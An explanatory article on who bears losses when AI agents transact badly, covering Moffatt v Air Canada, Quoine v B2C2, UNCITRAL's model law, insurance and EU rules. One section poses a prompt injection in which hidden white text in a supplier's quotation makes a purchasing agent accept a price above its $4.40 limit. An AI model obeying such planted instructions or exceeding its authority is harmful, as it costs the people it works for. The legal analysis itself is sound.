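When an agent agrees to a bad price or gives a customer false information, whoever has paid bears the loss first. They can then try to recover it from the counterparty, the company running the agent, a software vendor or an insurer. Courts have rarely had to decide such disputes, and the best-known ruling concerns a few hundred dollars in air fares.

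### The airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had "already travelled" could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare both ways and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the claim.

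In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. For such a claim, the customer has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

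The decision carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its rulings do not bind courts. The tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the employee who represented Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked. Air Canada cited its contract terms without producing them, so a company that did produce them might do better. The chatbot only gave information, so the case doesn't settle what happens when an agent accepts a price.

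### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, settles part of that question in American law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what the software did or the terms it reached. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same wording. Software can also form a contract with a person. According to the Act's official comments, the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The furniture maker therefore can't escape a deal just by showing that nobody read its agent's email.

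Section 10 gives some protection against errors, but only to people. If a customer types 100 cabinets instead of 10 and the shop's software gives her no chance to correct it, she can undo the order. To do so, she must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. If the shop's own agent orders 100,000 hinges instead of 10,000, the shop has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

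UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations' trade law commission, has a newer Model Law on Automated Contracting that expressly covers systems whose behaviour isn't fully predictable. It has no force until a country enacts it. Four of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Rule | Effect on the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A contract is not invalid only because no person reviewed it | The same as under section 14 |
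| 7 | Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected | It can't blame the software |
| 8 (optional) | The other side can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known this | It may escape a freak deal |
| 10 | Using an automated system does not excuse breaking the law | It can't use its agent as a defence |

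UNCITRAL's guide distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability, which is determined by other law. The guide's starting point is that a business bears the risk of its own system's output.

The rules on forming contracts plainly apply to AI agents, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote, after its office marketplace experiment, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". But Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* makes a good case that the rules fit awkwardly, because they developed around human acts such as browsing, reviewing and clicking. A principal might consent by installing the agent, by setting a $4.40 limit or by letting it run for another month, and each of these could imply different terms.

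### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated trades that had gone badly wrong on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that fetched prices from other exchanges, leaving few orders on its platform. The platform's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer.

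B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its selling price at 10 bitcoin per Ether whenever it had too little market data. B2C2 sold 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per Ether and the Ether was worth about 12 bitcoin in total. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

Quoine argued *unilateral mistake*, which can undo a contract when one side is wrong about a basic term and the other side knows it. Neither program could know anything in the legal sense, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known and intended. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. Anything he learned before the trades also counted, so B2C2 would have lost if he had discovered the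 problem and let the software run. But Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the buyers had wrongly assumed the platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have undone the trades. Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and Boonen wrote in an email the next morning of a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and argued that the law must also be able to deal with a hacker who disconnects a price feed. Mance's approach seems better for agents because it doesn't depend on finding a human who made the choice.

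The majority relied on the programs being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The court could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a decision by Boonen. An AI agent may answer the same email differently on different days, and it may accept a price that nobody chose. The "programmer" could be the AI developer, the vendor that built the purchasing agent or the employee who wrote its instructions, and it is possible that none of them thought about the deal.

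Suppose a seller's agent writes in its reasoning that the buyer has misplaced a decimal point, then accepts anyway. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, the seller did not know about the mistake. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish the state of mind behind an automated action but left the matter to judges. The trial judge in the Singapore case expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might "be said to have a mind of its own".

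### A hidden instruction in a quotation

Now suppose the hinge supplier sends a quotation for 100,000 hinges at $4.60 each. It includes an instruction in white type for AI agents to accept the price as final. The furniture maker's agent accepts, despite its $4.40 limit. A fair negotiation would have ended at about $4.20, so the loss is $40,000.

There is little case law on such a dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* (2026) reported no known Australian cases on liability for AI agents. The table shows who would probably bear the burden of proof in a common-law court, though details vary by country and state.

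| Argument | Who has to prove it | What they have to show | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract exists | Supplier | The furniture maker's agent accepted the offer | Which human act counts as consent |
| The agent had apparent authority | Supplier | It reasonably believed the agent could agree to $4.60 | Whether the rules for human agents apply to software |
| Mistake | Furniture maker | It was wrong about a term and the supplier knew | Whose knowledge counts, and whether a malfunction is a mistake about a term |
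| Unexpected action (Article 8, where enacted) | The Model Law doesn't specify | The acceptance was not reasonably foreseeable and the supplier knew or should have known this | Whether a well-known attack is unexpected |
| Fraud | Furniture maker | The supplier hid the line on purpose and it caused the acceptance | Whether a command to a machine counts as deceiving its owner |

The furniture maker would first argue that its agent had no authority to pay more than $4.40. With human agents, a principal is generally bound by acts within the agent's *actual* authority, which is what the principal allowed, or *apparent* authority, which is what the principal led others to believe it had allowed. An honest supplier couldn't have known about a secret limit, so it could usually hold the company to $4.60. A supplier that manipulated the agent would have a much weaker claim to have relied on its apparent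 authority.

But this argument doesn't cover deals within the agent's authority. If the hidden line had made the agent accept $4.39, the company would have lost $19,000 on such a deal. Mallesons also points out that AI agents are IT systems and not agents in the legal sense, because legal agency requires two legal persons. So a company may not be able to use the rule that generally protects principals when a human agent acts without authority. Mallesons advises companies to assume that they are liable for what their AI agents do.

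A company would do better to tell suppliers that a named buyer must confirm every price increase than to tell them its agent's limit. Disclosing the limit would defeat any claim of apparent authority above it but would ruin the company's bargaining position. Telling them about the confirmation rule keeps the limit secret and makes it unreasonable for a supplier to rely on the agent's acceptance alone. The company also has to object quickly when it discovers a bad deal, because knowingly taking delivery of the hinges could count as approving the price. LexBlog's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists such approval, called *ratification*, among the ways an agent's contract could bind a company.

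Mistake is a weak argument, even against a dishonest supplier. The $4.60 price was in plain view, and the furniture maker's mistake was to assume that its agent would stay within the limit. That resembles the buyers' assumption that Quoine's platform would work, which the majority did not treat as a mistake about a term. Article 8 fits the case better, and UNCITRAL's guide confirms that it covers interference by third parties. But the supplier could answer that prompt injection is well known, so the furniture maker should have expected its agent to be deceived by it. The furniture maker would have a stronger reply if it had installed a fixed price check and could show that the check had failed unexpectedly.

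Fraud describes the supplier's conduct best, but fraud usually involves a false statement, and "accept this price" is a command. The furniture maker could argue that a supplier who sends a quotation implies that it contains no hidden text meant to control the reader's software. That seems a reasonable extension of the law, but a court would have to make it.

The company would also have to prove that the hidden line caused the acceptance, since agents sometimes accept bad prices unprompted. It could rerun the agent many times on the quotation, with and without the line. If the agent accepts with probability p₁ when the line is there and p₀ when it is not, the chance that the line caused a given acceptance is

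1 − p₀/p₁

This is about 98% if the agent accepts in 90 of 100 runs with the line and 2 of 100 without it. If the counts are 30 and 20, it is only 33%, below the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Many American states require stronger proof for fraud. The formula assumes that the line never makes the agent refuse a price it would otherwise have accepted. The test also needs the original model, and Mallesons notes that developers have retired some leading models after only one to two years. Complete logs would help with both problems.

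If an outsider planted the line in the supplier's template without the supplier's knowledge, the furniture maker's claims of mistake and fraud would probably fail. The Singapore majority reasoned that one person's lie does not undo a contract with someone else who neither knew of it nor took part. The supplier would keep its $4.60, and the furniture maker would have a claim against the outsider, whom it may never find.

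Who bears the loss can also depend on how the company paid. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, when a cardholder disputes a payment as unauthorised, the merchant can bear the loss unless it proves proper authorisation. A signed mandate from the customer could supply that proof. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) describes a fast-track American review of who should bear the loss from fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The review isn't specific to agents, and it may not help a company whose agent paid the right amount to the right supplier under a bad contract.

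### What vendors and insurers pay

If the supplier goes bankrupt, the furniture maker may try to recover its loss from the companies that provided its agent. The Model Law leaves those claims to other law, so their outcome depends largely on the contracts. The furniture maker might have a contract only with the vendor that built the purchasing agent. That vendor buys access to a model from an AI developer and uses a third company's tool to read documents.

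Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to a sum such as one year's fees, exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for checking the output. The AI developer's contract with the vendor may have similar terms, so most of the loss stays with the company that deployed the agent. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, may not help if it covers only claims by outsiders, such as a copyright owner.

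A claim against the tool vendor depends on what went wrong. If the tool accurately copied white text from a quotation, it arguably worked as intended. A customer has a better case when the vendor's own security failed, as in the Drift breach, though the cap may still apply.

Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss, depending on the policy's wording. A crime policy might cover only payments made because someone deceived an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee. A cyber policy might require unauthorised access to a computer system, but the supplier only sent a document to an inbox that anyone could write to. The insurer might also exclude all losses caused by AI.

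If L is the loss, V is what vendors pay, D is the deductible and M is the most the insurer will pay, then a covered company is left with

L − V − min(M, L − V − D)

as long as the loss remaining after the vendor's payment exceeds the deductible. Suppose the vendor's liability is capped at $12,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the policy pays up to $25,000 for fraud. These figures are invented, but they show how much two clauses can change the result for the $40,000 loss.

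| Vendor's contract | Insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Furniture maker bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable up to the cap | Covers the loss | $12,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 |
| Not liable for output | Covers the loss | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Liable up to the cap | Excludes AI | $12,000 | $0 | $28,000 |
| Not liable for output | Excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

Insurers have good reason to be careful, because a single hidden instruction could deceive the agent of every customer using the same model. Pooling risks normally works because one customer's loss, such as a fire, doesn't cause another's. LexBlog anticipates class actions over errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions. A vendor with a liability cap of $12,000 per customer could still owe $12 million if a thousand customers had valid claims.

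Executives may bear some of the risk personally. At American public companies, they must certify that they have designed and evaluated effective internal controls. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) says it is unclear whether an agent's programmed limits would satisfy that requirement. The report adds that procurement rules in industries such as healthcare and finance assume that a human authorised each transaction.

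Many disputes over agents may never produce a public ruling, because commercial contracts often send them to private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, arguing that agents' deals need new legal infrastructure. The association has an interest in that conclusion, since it runs arbitrations. But it also warns that nobody may be able to explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority, a practical problem that any court would face too.

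### What European law adds

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy notes that it covers AI and other software. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products placed on the market after December 8 and includes presumptions that make a defect easier to prove. Some member states may miss the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills.

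The directive would not help the furniture maker recover its $40,000, because it covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. It could help a household whose appliances burned out because faulty grid software let the voltage rise too high. The household would have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer had been careless.

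The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use AI, with fines for breaches, but leaves compensation to other laws. Its high-risk rules cover AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. They require risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against attack. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not all AI in these sectors counts as high-risk. An agent that adjusts voltage limits might qualify, while one that answers billing questions probably wouldn't.

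These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. The amendment also clarifies the scope of the grace period for some systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

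The delay doesn't protect a utility from ordinary negligence claims if its agent damages a factory or injures someone. Mallesons, writing about Australian law, expects courts to examine an organisation's safeguards and human oversight, and warns that replacing a person with an untested agent could itself be negligent. A European court could apply similar scrutiny before 2027, and a utility that had let an agent operate switches without an independent check would have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate.
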